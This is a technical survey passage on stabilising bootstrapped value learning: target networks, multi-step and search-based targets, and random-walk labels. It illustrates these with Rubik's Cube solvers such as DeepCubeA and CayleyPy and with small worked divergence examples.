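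ReMERT did better than its competitors on four of six simulated control tasks and about as well on the other two. One of those two, HalfCheetah, has no real end because every attempt runs until a time limit, so the distance to the end gives no information about the error. Liu and colleagues left ReMERT out of their robot-arm tests because the goal there moves between attempts, so the same state can be near the end in one attempt and far from it in the next. ReMERN doesn't depend on a fixed goal, and on those tasks it learned faster than DisCor and reached higher success rates. ReMERT scored higher than the DQN it was based on in each of five Atari games, but each gain was smaller than the reported spread of ReMERT's scores. *MAC-PO* (Mei, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) later extended the regret calculation to teams of cooperating programs.

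The Rubik's Cube meets ReMERT's conditions well. Its goal is fixed, its moves have no random outcomes, and every solution has an end.

### Scramble depth, distant cubes and the evidence from DeepCubeA

For the cube, the number of random turns is only an upper bound on the distance from the solution. Of all sequences of three quarter turns, 18% leave the cube one move from the solution, where it gets a weight of 1/3 instead of the 1 its distance would justify. This error can only make a weight too small, so a distant cube never gets the weight of a near one.

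For long scrambles, depth gives almost no information about distance from the goal. Any 2×2 cube can be solved in 14 quarter turns or fewer, but Lapan scrambled his with up to 200, so about 93% of his training cubes had a depth greater than any possible distance. Under 1/D, a cube with 20 random turns would count ten times as much as one with 200, although both are close to random. Random scrambles can still be good training data. The method in *Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (2021) trains a network directly on scrambles that start from the goal. It found near-optimal solutions and outperformed DeepCubeA on the cube and two other puzzles.

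A more serious objection is that the weights take training away from the cubes that are hardest to solve. A thoroughly scrambled cube is about 21 moves from the solution on average. With depths from 1 to 30, cubes scrambled with 20 turns or more account for 37% of the loss without weights and 11% with them. The 12 cubes that are one turn from solved account for 25% of the weighted loss. If the solved cube's value is fixed at 0, the targets for those 12 cubes never change, so a network could learn them early and need little further practice. In Lapan's experiments, the 1/D weights gave a better policy for lightly scrambled cubes but seemed to slow learning on deeper ones. He suggested making the weights less aggressive later in training, which DisCor's weights do automatically if the error estimates are good.

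Agostinelli and colleagues trained DeepCubeA without these weights, drawing each cube's scramble depth uniformly from 1 to 30. Its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, compared with 20.7 for the shortest possible. DeepCube, which used ADI, averaged 30.6 on a different set of thoroughly scrambled cubes. DeepCubeA's network still learned the cubes near the goal first. Agostinelli and colleagues compare this to prioritised sweeping, an older method that chooses which states to update next by how much the values they depend on have changed.

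So the weights aren't necessary for good results, at least in DeepCubeA's setup. The comparison doesn't show that they were useless in ADI, because DeepCubeA also fixed the goal's value, dropped the policy output, used a different optimiser, replaced the tree search with A* and trained on targets from a delayed copy of the network. When Agostinelli and colleagues updated that copy in every round, as ADI does, training sometimes became unstable even with the goal's value fixed at zero.

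## Delayed copies of the network as the source of targets

ADI computes each round's targets with the newest weights, so every correction to the network also changes the next targets. A target network slows this feedback. It is a copy of the network with its own weights, w⁻, and is used only to compute targets. Training adjusts the current network, usually called the online network, and the copy's weights follow with a delay.

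### Periodic copies and slow averages

Mnih and colleagues introduced the target network in 2015 with DQN. Its target is

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; w⁻)

and after every K updates the program overwrites the copy with the current weights, w⁻ ← w. Between two copies, the target for a given move never changes, so training is ordinary supervised regression on fixed labels. Each block of K updates is then an approximate sweep of value iteration. At the end of the block, all the targets jump at once.

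Other programs, including soft actor-critic, move the copy a little after every update:

w⁻ ← τw + (1 − τ)w⁻

Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, usually small. Pleiss, Harrison and Schiffer (2026), in *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft update and DQN's periodic copy a hard update. A soft copy is a weighted average of all earlier versions of the network, and with τ = 0.005 their weighted average age is about 200 updates. The targets change gradually, without sudden jumps. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) lists a third arrangement, used in double Q-learning, where two networks supply each other's targets.

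Hard copies remain in use. The Atari experiments in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replace the target network every 10,000 decisions in runs of 1.25 million, or at most 125 times per run. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) points out that even some methods designed to work without a target network improved when later work added one.

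### DeepCubeA's loss threshold

DeepCubeA's training method, deep approximate value iteration (DAVI), has no fixed period. It replaces the copy only when the online network has fitted the current targets well:

1. Produce 10,000 cubes by scrambling the solved cube, drawing the number of random turns for each uniformly from 1 to 30.
2. Run the copy on the 12 children of each cube, using 0 for the solved cube, and set the target to 1 plus the lowest of the 12 costs.
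3. Adjust the online network to reduce the mean squared error against these targets.
4. Every 5,000 iterations, check the loss. If it is below 0.05, replace the copy with the online network. Otherwise keep the old copy.
5. Stop after one million iterations.

The run took 36 hours and covered 10 billion cubes. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.22 moves between estimate and target. Good children are two moves closer to the solved state than bad ones, so gaps of this size seldom change which child looks best.

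The schedule allows at most 200 copies. Cubes one move from the solution have correct targets from the start, because the solved cube's cost is fixed at 0. Without generalisation, each copy extends correct targets one move further from the solution, so a cube 26 moves away needs at least 25 copies.

When Agostinelli and colleagues replaced the copy at every iteration instead of using the threshold, they saw occasional instability, and performance stopped improving after a certain point. The threshold gave better and more stable results, but they don't report figures for this comparison.

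Errors can still add up from copy to copy. If every fit were wrong by up to η moves on every cube, with η below 1, the final estimate for a cube d moves from solved could be wrong by up to dη moves, which is 4.4 moves for η = 0.22 and d = 20. DeepCubeA seldom overestimated by more than one move, well below this worst case.

### What delay cannot prevent

In the two-state example, the estimates are w and 2w and the true values are 0. Suppose training samples both states equally often and fits the formula completely to each copy. With w⁻ in the copy, both targets are 2γw⁻, and the best fit to them is

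w = (6γ/5) w⁻

Each copy therefore multiplies w by 6γ/5. This factor is above 1 when γ is above 5/6, the same threshold above which training without a copy diverges. Copying more often doesn't change the threshold. With only one weight, a small step toward the best fit moves w in the same direction as the complete fit, so if the complete fit moves w away from 0, every smaller step does too.

The delay only slows the divergence. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the average updates give:

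| Updates between copies | Growth of w per copy | Updates until w is 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 100 |
| 10 | 17.7% | 280 |
| 100 | 18.8% | 2,700 |
| 10,000 | 18.8% | 270,000 |

Soft updates don't help either. The weight w grows for every positive τ, by about 0.09% per update at τ = 0.005, so a run that ends early enough could look stable.

DAVI's threshold would stop the growth, but at a wrong value. The formula can't match both targets, so even after a complete fit the loss is 0.39 times the square of w⁻. Starting from w = 0.1, the program would replace the copy eight times. The loss would then stay at 0.06, above the threshold, so the program would never replace the copy again, and w would settle at 0.47, further from 0 than at the start. On the cube, if the program stopped replacing the copy, that would similarly be a sign that the network can't fit its targets.

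### When a long enough delay works

Baird's star diverges without a target network when γ is above 14/15, but converges if the delay between copies is long enough. Its value formula can represent any values for the six states, so a complete fit to one copy's targets reproduces them exactly. Repeating this with each new copy is the same as value iteration with a table, which converges for every γ below 1. The delay doesn't need to be long. With γ = 0.99, α = 0.1 and all six moves averaged in each update, training diverges if the copy is replaced every one to four updates, and converges if it is replaced every five or more.

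The two examples differ in whether repeated complete fits converge. A long delay brings training close to that procedure, for better or worse.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, proves a general version for linear formulas. One complete fit multiplies the errors in the weights by a matrix A. With K updates between copies, the errors are instead multiplied by

A + (I − αG)ᴷ (I − A)

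from one copy to the next. I is the identity matrix, and G depends on the features and the sampling proportions. In the two-state example both matrices are single numbers, A = 6γ/5 and G = 5/2. If α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of G, the second term disappears as K grows and only A matters.

In Q-learning, A also depends on which actions currently look best, so it can change at every copy. Lee's condition therefore covers all possible sequences of these matrices. Their joint spectral radius is the fastest long-run growth per step that any such sequence can produce. If it is below 1, Lee proves that training converges from any starting weights for every sufficiently long period and every sufficiently small positive τ. The limit is an exact solution of the projected Bellman equation, whose values stay the same after a Bellman step and a best fit. At τ = 0 the copy never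 changes, so training does not converge to this solution.

Earlier proofs, which Lee reviews, changed the algorithm or added assumptions. Zhang and colleagues (2021) used projections and a penalty on the weights, which changes the solution. Chen and colleagues (2023) used truncation, and their guarantee leaves an approximation error. Fellows and colleagues (2023) treated training with a target network as a partial fit to each set of targets. Their analysis covers nonlinear formulas, under conditions on how smooth the formulas are and how well behaved the fitting problem is. Che and colleagues (2024) showed, under extra assumptions, that a target network can stabilise off-policy value estimation when a linear formula has more weights than it needs, as Baird's does.

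Lee's theorem doesn't give the required period, and nobody can compute the joint spectral radius for a deep network whose features change during training. A radius above 1 doesn't prove divergence either, because training may never follow the worst sequence.

Delay can also cause divergence. Lee notes that examples are easy to find, and two states are enough for one. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, which ends the task, and there are no rewards. The value formula has a single weight w and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value −3w. State 1 supplies 90% of the samples. With γ = 0.99, fitting the delayed targets completely before each copy multiplies w by −1.485, so w changes sign and grows at every copy. Without a delay and with α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 0.55, and training converges quickly because the target shrinks along with the estimate. With the same α, training still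 converges if the network is copied every eight updates or fewer, but diverges if it is copied every nine or more.

### How often to replace the copy

Even when training converges, the period affects how fast it learns and how accurate it becomes. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, analyse this for Q-learning with a table. Let Eₙ be the largest error in the table after n copies, and let ηₙ be the expected error left by the updates between copy n and copy n + 1, measured against an exact Bellman step. On average,

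Eₙ₊₁ ≤ γEₙ + ηₙ

The first term comes from the contraction, and the second is the error from stopping early. If η is the same in every period, the bound levels off at η/(1 − γ), or 20η for γ = 0.95. With suitably decreasing step sizes, η falls in proportion to 1/√K, so halving this final error takes a period four times as long.

Early in training, E is large and a rough fit is enough to make progress. Later, the fitting error dominates. Weissmann and colleagues conclude that the period should grow geometrically, with

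Kₙ = K₀ γ^(−2n/3)

For γ = 0.7 the period between copies grows by 27% per copy, and for γ = 0.99 it doubles about every 103 copies. The worst-case bound on the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to log(1/ε)/ε² for the best fixed period and to 1/ε² for the growing period, which is a small improvement.

The difference was larger in their experiments. They ran Q-learning 50 times per setting on a 4 × 4 grid whose rewards are very noisy in some squares. With γ = 0.9, the error fell early under fixed periods of 1,000 and 10,000 updates but then stayed large, and only a period of 100,000 brought it down to about 0.1. With γ = 0.95, the period of 1,000 failed from the start. Growing periods reduced the error more steadily, and the results depended less on the starting period, although at γ = 0.95 starting at 1,000 could still leave a substantial error. Growing periods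 also stabilised a DQN on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, trained with plain gradient descent instead of the usual Adam optimiser to stay close to the theory.

These results apply only partly to the Rubik's Cube. The cube has no random rewards or moves, and DAVI evaluates all 12 children, so DAVI's targets contain no sampling noise and its fitting errors come from the network. DAVI also uses γ = 1, for which the formula gives a constant period and the bounds become infinite.

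Weissmann and colleagues also suggest replacing the copy as soon as the fit reaches a chosen accuracy, with a sequence of thresholds instead of a fixed number of updates. DAVI's rule from 2019 is a simple version with one threshold for the whole run. By the argument above, a constant threshold limits the final accuracy, and lowering it late in training could help. But if the network couldn't meet the lower threshold, the copy would never change again.

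### Reducing the cost of delay

With a table and exact average updates, learning is already stable, so a target network only slows it. In Lee's analysis, the worst-case error shrinks by a factor of γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)ᴷ per copy, where α is the step size and K is the number of updates between copies. For γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, halving the error takes about 690 updates if the copy is replaced after every update, 1,060 if it is replaced every 10 updates, and 6,900 if it is replaced every 100.

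Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, describes the same drawback in deep reinforcement learning, where the program needs more experience to learn the same thing. Kobayashi lists earlier remedies, some of which change how weights pass to the copy, for instance by holding back doubtful ones. *Memory Merge DQN* (2026) builds the copy from several stored versions of the network, giving extra weight to the newest and including older versions where their weights mattered most.

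Pleiss and colleagues leave the copy alone and choose which moves to train on. For each move they compute two targets, one from the copy and one from the online network. Let δ̄ be the gap between the copy's target and the current estimate, and δ the gap for the online network's target. If both gaps have the same sign and δ is at least as large, the move gets the highest score, 1. Otherwise its score is

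|δ| / (|δ| + |δ − δ̄|)

For a current estimate of 5 and a copy's target of 7, the scores are:

| Online network's target | δ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.25 |

The program draws twice as many stored moves as it needs and trains on the half with the highest scores. The targets still come from the copy. The rationale is that the online network approximates the next copy, so training toward a target that conflicts with it is likely to be undone soon. In 97.8% of snapshots from DQN runs on four MinAtar games (simplified Atari games), the online network's weights were closer to the next copy's weights than the current copy's were.

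This selection raised the peak score of a double DQN in eight of ten Atari games, with a median gain of 38% and a wide confidence interval of 4% to 99%. Training took 3.3% longer. Doubling the batch size, which uses as many network evaluations, gave about the same results as the ordinary program. With soft actor-critic, which uses soft updates, the selection sped up learning on five of six simulated control tasks, but training took 18% longer. The selection also made long periods less harmful. When the MinAtar period rose from 1,000 to 10,000 updates, the ordinary DQN's average learning score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.292 to 0.226. With the selection, it fell from 0.420 to 0.411.

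Two versions of one network can agree and both be wrong, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. The selection also changes the sampling proportions, and in the two-state example this makes w grow faster. Suppose the copy has w⁻ = 1 and the online network has reached w = 1.1. At state 1, both targets are above the estimate and the online one is higher, so the score is 1. At state 2, both targets are below the estimate, but the online one is only slightly below it, so the score is 0.1. The program would keep the samples from state 1 and drop those from state 2, which are the only ones that lower w. A complete fit would then nearly double w with every copy, compared with a 19% increase under equal sampling. Pleiss and colleagues saw no harmful concentration on a few states in their experiments, but they have no guarantee against it.

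A target network also doubles the memory the value network needs. To save memory, Vincent and colleagues keep an old copy of only the last layer, which turns the network's features into action values. The earlier layers are shared with the online network, so the features of the next state are always current. The targets are therefore less stable than with a full copy, because they change as the shared layers learn.

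They combine this with learning several rounds of value iteration at once. The network has K + 1 last layers, called heads (K here counts rounds, not updates). Training fits head 1 to targets from head 0, head 2 to targets from head 1, and so on, while head 0 stays fixed. At regular intervals, each head copies the weights of the next, which moves head 0 forward by one round. With a full copy, training would cover only one round per interval.

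Vincent and colleagues tested the design on 15 Atari games and measured average performance over all of training. All versions used layer normalisation, which a later section covers. Removing the target network lowered performance by 10%, and keeping an old copy of the last layer recovered part of that drop. With nine rounds in parallel, the network did 6% better than with a full target network, while using about as many weights as the version without one. With 49 rounds performance fell slightly, perhaps because one set of shared features can't support so many heads.

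## Targets that rely less on the network's own estimates

A target network delays the use of the network's estimates in the targets, but it doesn't change how much of each target they make up. A one-step target still consists of one real reward and one estimate. Other methods put more known information into the target, such as several real rewards or the result of a search, and some leave out the estimate entirely. The methods below are ordered roughly from the most bootstrapping to none.

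### Several real rewards before the estimate

A multi-step target, or n-step return, adds up n rewards that the program actually received and then uses the estimate for the state it reached:

y = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ v(sₙ; w⁻)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the ordinary bootstrapped target. If n reaches the end of the task, the target contains no estimate and is called a Monte Carlo return. For n in between, the target includes the estimate's error multiplied by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, γⁿ is 0.90 for n = 10 and 0.53 for n = 64.

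Longer targets can turn divergence into convergence because they multiply the network's own estimate by a smaller factor. In the two-state example with equal sampling, each complete fit to one-step targets multiplies w by 6γ/5. All rewards are zero, so n-step targets change this to 6γⁿ/5. At γ = 0.99, that is below 1 when n is at least 19, so w shrinks to its correct value of 0. This fits the Atari runs by van Hasselt and colleagues, in which longer targets reduced soft divergence more than any other change.

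Without a discount, γⁿ is 1, so the target includes the estimate's full error. Multi-step targets still help because the chain of estimates from a state to the goal is shorter. If every backup adds an error of b, the estimate for a state d moves from the goal accumulates an error of db with one-step targets and about db/n with n-step targets.

Multi-step targets, however, are biased when the recorded moves are worse than the ones the program would choose now. Suppose the program once stepped left from square 2 of the four-square line, then right twice, and ended at square 3. With correct estimates, the one-step target for stepping left from square 2 is 1 + J(1) = 2, which is right. The three-step target is 3 + J(3) = 6, which is too high because it includes the effect of the two bad moves that followed. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) describes this as evaluating a move on the false assumption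 that the program will go on behaving as it did in the recording.

If the final estimate is correct, this error can only raise the cost, because no recorded route is shorter than the shortest one. A multi-step cost is therefore an upper limit on the true cost, and a multi-step reward total is a lower limit on the true value. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* uses inequalities of this kind. It keeps the one-step target and adds constraints across several steps to correct any estimates that contradict the recorded rewards.

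*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) removes the mismatch differently, by training a model that samples the state the current policy would reach after n moves, with n capped to keep training stable. The target's accuracy then depends on the model's accuracy. When rewards or moves are random, sums of rewards over more moves also contain more noise, which *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) tries to reduce.

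### Errors that add up over long tasks

To measure whether errors accumulate, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, built a task they call a combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the program one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every move gives a reward of −1, and there is no discount. They trained one DQN with one-step targets and one with 64-step targets on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. In the longest lock, information from the goal passes through about 4,096 backups with one-step targets but only 64 with 64-step targets. They chose the training data so that the correct values were the same for both networks, which rules out the off-policy bias.

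The one-step network's performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. The two networks matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step network's values were much further from the true ones. Its errors also grew with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower target updates helped little or not at all. Park and colleagues concede that some extreme setting might still make one-step training work.

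A similar pattern appears in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a fixed set of recorded moves. Researchers generated up to a billion moves for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely at the hardest, which involves moving many blocks. One method still did not solve them all with up to 35 times as many weights. Switching it to multi-step targets, with the same network size, improved its results on many of the tasks.

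But multi-step targets weren't enough for the block task. Progress there required a two-level policy, with one level choosing an intermediate goal and the other choosing the moves toward it. No method mastered all four tasks. Park and colleagues also note that multi-step methods rely on the recorded moves being nearly optimal over short stretches.

*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) gives small examples in which learning from short stretches must fail even with unlimited data. In one, a greedy action earns 1 at each of H + 1 steps, but taking it even once leads to a penalty of M at the end. With H = 10 and M = 100, a learner that counts only the first 11 rewards prefers the greedy policy because it scores that policy at 11, when the true return is −89. The example applies to targets that sum n rewards and add no value estimate.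 An n-step target that adds the value of the state it reaches would pass the penalty back, provided the state records whether the greedy action has been taken.

Recent methods shorten the chain of backups further by splitting routes in half. In a task where the only reward is 1 for arrival, the value of going from s to g is γ raised to the distance between them. Distances along a route add up, so the values multiply:

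V(s, g) ≥ V(s, m) V(m, g)

The two sides are equal if m lies on a shortest route. A 4,000-step route then needs about 12 successive halvings instead of the 4,000 backups that one-step targets need. *Transitive RL* (2025) applies this idea to tasks of up to that length. However, the network has to learn values between arbitrary pairs of states, and training has to find a good m. *GTRL* (2026) identifies the maximum over all possible m as the method's drawback. A maximum over noisy estimates also brings back the upward bias of Q-learning. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) avoids the search for m by splitting each recorded route at its midpoint.

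A Rubik's Cube is never more than 26 moves from solved, about a tenth of the length of the shortest lock, so accumulated error should matter much less for the cube.

### Searching before bootstrapping

When the program knows the result of every move, it can look n moves ahead and doesn't need recorded routes. The target is the lowest total of moves made plus estimated moves remaining, over all sequences of n moves. This equals the result of n exact sweeps of value iteration, and it has no off-policy bias because it considers every sequence.

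The computation required grows quickly with search depth. Each position of a Rubik's Cube has 12 others one move away and 114 two moves away. Agostinelli and colleagues tried a two-move search for DeepCubeA's targets and got about the same performance as with one move. Training took five times as long, even though they raised the number of graphics processors generating the targets from six to 20.

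The network trained on exact distances did no better overall, so the remaining errors probably come from the network's limited capacity or the choice of training cubes rather than from bootstrapping. That would explain why the deeper search didn't help.

Hadar, Agostinelli and Shperberg (2025), in *Beyond Single-Step Updates*, change both the labels and the training states. They object that DeepCubeA trains on random scrambles, which don't resemble the states a search visits. A search extends the states with the lowest estimates, so it can spend most of its time in regions where the network's estimates are far too low. Random sampling seldom reaches these regions, so training rarely corrects the errors there. They also object that a one-step target contains only one known cost and the rest is an estimate.

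Their method, limited-horizon Bellman-based learning, works as follows:

1. Sample a state, and search from it using the target network's estimates. Stop after extending a fixed number of states, for example 100.
2. Take the frontier, which consists of the states that the search has generated but not extended.
3. For every state in the search, set the target to the lowest total of the path cost to a frontier state and the estimate there. The goal's value is 0.
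4. Train the network on all these states.

Passing distances backwards from the frontier one state at a time could go wrong, because the search graph may contain loops. Hadar and colleagues instead add an artificial node and connect it to each frontier state with an edge whose length is that state's estimate. They then reverse all the edges and run Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path method, once from the artificial node. Each state's target is its distance from that node.

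In one of their illustrations, a state is three moves from the goal but its best neighbour has an estimate of 5, so the one-step target is 6. A search that reaches the goal gives the correct target of 3 immediately.

One experiment compared three versions, all with DeepCubeA's network design: the original method, which used one-step targets on random scrambles; one-step targets on states from searches; and the full method. On a sliding puzzle with 35 tiles, both search-based versions solved all 200 test positions by 80% of the way through training, while the original method never solved them all during training. For one position with nearly every tile in place, the original network estimated 3.1 moves to the goal. The search-trained networks estimated 14.6 to 16.3, which better reflected how hard the position was.

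On the Rubik's Cube, the one-step network trained on random scrambles solved 68.8% of the tests when the search expanded one state at a time. It also generated about 100 times as many states as the networks trained with one-step targets on search states. All versions solved every test when the search expanded 100 or more states at once, though the network trained on scrambles still generated far more states.

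The version with search states and ordinary one-step targets consistently beat the full method on the cube. The gain came from training on the states that a search visits, and reducing the bootstrapping didn't help. This resembles the corrective feedback that Kumar and colleagues describe, since the search finds states whose estimates are too low and training then raises them. On the other two puzzles, the longer targets usually helped too.

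The third puzzle, Lights Out, shows how much the comparison depends on settings. The original method solved between 4.7% and 13.2% of the tests, but DeepCubeA had solved all of its Lights Out tests in 2019. In their search, Agostinelli and colleagues had multiplied the number of moves so far by 0.2. Hadar and colleagues used 0.6, which makes the search more cautious and slower, and limited each attempt to ten minutes.

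### Game results and exact distances as labels

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, trains its value network without bootstrapping. It plays against itself and labels every position with the final result of that game (win, loss or draw). Once a game ends, its labels stay fixed as the network's weights change. But the labels depend on how well AlphaZero played, so the program needs new games as it improves.

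McAleer and colleagues point out that such games always end with a result, whereas the Rubik's Cube has only one solved state. Ten billion attempts of 1,000 random turns each would visit about 10¹³ positions, and the chance that at least one is solved is about one in four million.

For the cube, the exact distance would be the ideal label, but computing it requires a solver that already finds shortest solutions. The solver that Agostinelli and colleagues used relies on group theory and 182 gigabytes of tables, and it took an average of 2.2 seconds per test cube. DeepCubeA trained on 10 billion cubes, and at that speed, labelling just a million thoroughly scrambled ones in sequence would take about 25 days.

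Exact labels also don't guarantee good moves. A greedy search with the network trained on them did worse than DeepCubeA on lightly scrambled cubes. Greedy search depends on the differences between the network's estimates for neighbouring cubes, which the average squared error over all cubes doesn't measure directly.

### The scramble as its own solution

For any puzzle whose training positions are made by scrambling from the goal, the number of scramble moves is a label that takes less computation. Undoing a scramble of k turns solves the cube in k moves, so k is the length of a real solution. Using k as the label is the same as using a multi-step target that runs all the way to the goal. The label contains no estimate, but its off-policy bias is at its largest because a random scramble is rarely the shortest route.

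*Self-Supervision is All You Need for Solving Rubik's Cube* (Takano, first posted in 2021 and published in 2023) uses scrambles to train a policy network instead of a value network. Its method, EfficientCube, trains the network to predict the last turn of the scramble, and the solver then makes the opposite turn. This works because any particular scramble of k turns has a probability of 1 in 12ᵏ, so when a cube is near the goal, its short scrambles are much more likely than any particular long one. The most likely last turn therefore usually came from a cube closer to the solution. After long scrambles, all 12 turns become almost equally likely, so the labels carry little information.

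Chervov, Khoruzhii and colleagues (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach That Beats Large Rubik's Cubes*, train a network to predict k, the number of turns in the scramble, using squared error. Their project, CayleyPy, treats puzzles as graphs with states as nodes and moves as edges. Their scrambles never undo the previous turn and, for the standard cube, are at most 26 turns long.

With squared error and unlimited data, such a network learns the average length of the random walks that reach a state. This average needn't rise with the true distance, because it also depends on how many routes lead to the state. Suppose the goal has ten neighbours. One of them, A, is a dead end, and the other nine all lead to a state B, two moves from the goal. A random walk leaving the goal enters A only one time in ten. If the walk continues until it has visited both A and B, it first reaches A after 37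 steps on average and B after 4.4. A network trained on these labels would rank B as much closer to the goal than A.

On the cube, every state has 12 neighbours, so the distortion is less extreme, but the number of routes still varies. Of the 114 cubes two moves from the solution, 18 have two shortest routes and the other 96 have one. The 18 have two because turns of opposite faces can come in either order and a half turn can go in either direction. The labels also bunch together far from the goal. For a cube 20 moves away, every label must lie between 20 and 26.

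More data eventually stops helping because extra walks only give a better estimate of the average walk length, which is the wrong quantity. In tests on 20 cubes, the average solution length was 21.16 moves after training on 4 billion cubes, 21.12 after 8 billion and 21.19 after 16 billion. Chervov and colleagues found that more data also stopped helping on the 4×4×4 cube and for networks of several sizes. Deeper networks trained on the same data still gave shorter solutions, so the labels weren't the only limit.

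Despite these labels, the solver did very well on large cubes. It uses beam search, which keeps the W states with the lowest estimates after every move and extends all of them. A wide beam can succeed despite many mistakes in the estimates. On the 4×4×4 cube, 29 separately trained networks, with the best solution kept for each cube, averaged 46.5 moves, against 53.5 for the best entries from a 2023 competition with over a thousand teams. On the 5×5×5 cube, 69 networks averaged 92.2 moves, against 96.6 for the best entries. Chervov and colleagues beat the best competition entry on every cube.

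### Random-walk labels first, Bellman updates second

Random-walk labels are cheap but biased, while Bellman updates aim at the true distance but start from random estimates. Chervov, Obozov and colleagues (2026), in *CayleyPy RL*, combine the two. They first train the network to predict walk lengths. They then switch to bootstrapped targets and limit each one to the range from 0 to k:

y = min( k, max( 0, 1 + min J(neighbour) ) )

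k is the length of the walk that produced the state. The true distance can't be greater than k, so the upper limit only removes values that are certainly wrong. It also stops the targets from growing without bound, because none can exceed the length of the longest walk. Unlike DeepCubeA, the published algorithm has no delayed copy of the network and doesn't set the goal's estimate to zero. The lower limit partly makes up for not setting the goal to zero. If the estimates were stored in a table instead of a network, no state could settle at a value more than one move below its true distance.

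They tested the method on a puzzle in which n numbered items stand in a row. A move either shifts the whole row one place left or right, with the end item wrapping around, or swaps the first two items. They measured the rank correlation between estimated and true distances, which is 1 for a perfect ordering. For n = 10, it was 0.923 after 50 rounds of training on walk lengths, and 0.939 after five such rounds and 50 rounds of Bellman updates.

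For n = 28, they tried to solve the arrangement they believe to be the hardest, which should take 378 moves. Each row summarises ten training runs:

| Rounds on walk lengths | Rounds of Bellman updates | Runs that found a solution | Median solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70% | 516 |
| 30 | 0 | 70% | 650 |
| 30 | 200 | 80% | 402 |
| 0 | 230 | 20% | 471 |

Bellman updates alone usually failed, which supports training on walk lengths first. After that training, Bellman updates shortened the median solution considerably, but the difference in success rate comes from a single run out of ten. The comparison also doesn't hold computation equal, since each Bellman round has to evaluate every neighbour of every state. Chervov and colleagues describe the overall gain as consistent but not very large.

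### Solution length, computation and required knowledge

Three of these methods have results on the same 1,000 cubes, for which the shortest solutions average 20.64 moves:

| Method | Label | Training cubes | Search | Average solution | Shortest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCubeA | one-step bootstrapped target | 10 billion | A*, 6.6 million states | 21.50 | 60.3% |
| EfficientCube | last random turn | 52 billion | beam of 262,144 | 21.26 | 69.8% |
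| CayleyPy, 1 network | number of random turns | 8 billion | beam of 262,144 | 21.14 | 75.4% |
| CayleyPy, 1 network | number of random turns | 8 billion | beam of 16.8 million | 20.69 | 97.3% |
| CayleyPy, 26 networks | number of random turns | 8 billion each | beam of 16.8 million each | 20.67 | 98.4% |

Most of the improvement in the last two rows comes from the search. With the beam of 16.8 million, even a network with one hidden layer and 340,000 weights found a shortest solution for 90.4% of the cubes. DeepCubeA's network has 14.7 million weights.

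The table therefore doesn't show that random-walk labels are better than bootstrapped ones. A beam of 262,144 evaluates up to about 50 million states for a 21-move solution, about seven times as many as DeepCubeA's search, and the wide beam evaluates up to about 2.6 billion. EfficientCube and the first CayleyPy row have the same beam width, so they allow a closer comparison. CayleyPy's result was slightly better with a quarter of the weights. On the same machine, Chervov and colleagues trained CayleyPy in under 5 hours, compared with 86 for EfficientCube, and it took 11 seconds per cube, compared with 288.

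The labels differ more clearly in how much computation training takes. Each of DeepCubeA's targets takes 12 evaluations by the target network, or 120 billion over the whole run, and training took 36 hours on eight graphics processors. A random-walk label takes no evaluations, and Chervov and colleagues used a single, newer processor.

The methods also differ in what they require from the task. Multi-step targets need only recorded moves and rewards, so they suit robots and games whose rules the program doesn't know. Search-based targets need a model that gives the result of every move. Training from scrambles, as DeepCubeA, EfficientCube and CayleyPy do, needs a known goal and a way to move backwards from it. For Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes that can get stuck, Agostinelli and colleagues generated training states by pulling boxes away from their targets. Random-walk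 labels depend even more on moving backwards, because the walk back to the goal has to be a valid solution with a known path cost. This can fail when moves have random outcomes, since undoing a move may not lead back to the same state. Exact distances require a solver for the problem the network is meant to solve, so they are mainly useful for replacing a large table with a small network. DeepCubeA's network takes up 0.06 gigabytes, compared with 182 for the exact solver.

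## Optimisers and corrected gradients

Longer targets and scramble labels change what a network learns from. Other methods can keep the one-step bootstrapped target and change how the weights respond to it. Some restore the part of the gradient that the standard update leaves out, and others change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

### Why the standard update follows no fixed loss

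A simple test shows why the standard update is generally not the downhill slope of any fixed loss. For a true slope, the effect of one weight on another's update is the same in both directions. The two-state example fails this test even with a table. State 1 leads to state 2, which leads back to itself, and with shares d₁ and d₂ of the samples the average changes are:

- αd₁ [γv(2) − v(1)] for v(1)
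- −αd₂ (1 − γ) v(2) for v(2)

Raising v(2) changes the update of v(1), but raising v(1) doesn't change the update of v(2). So this update isn't the gradient of any function of the two values. The table still converges, but only because the Bellman update is a contraction. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh, 2026) leaves temporal-difference learning and Q-learning out of its convergence proofs because their updates aren't gradients.

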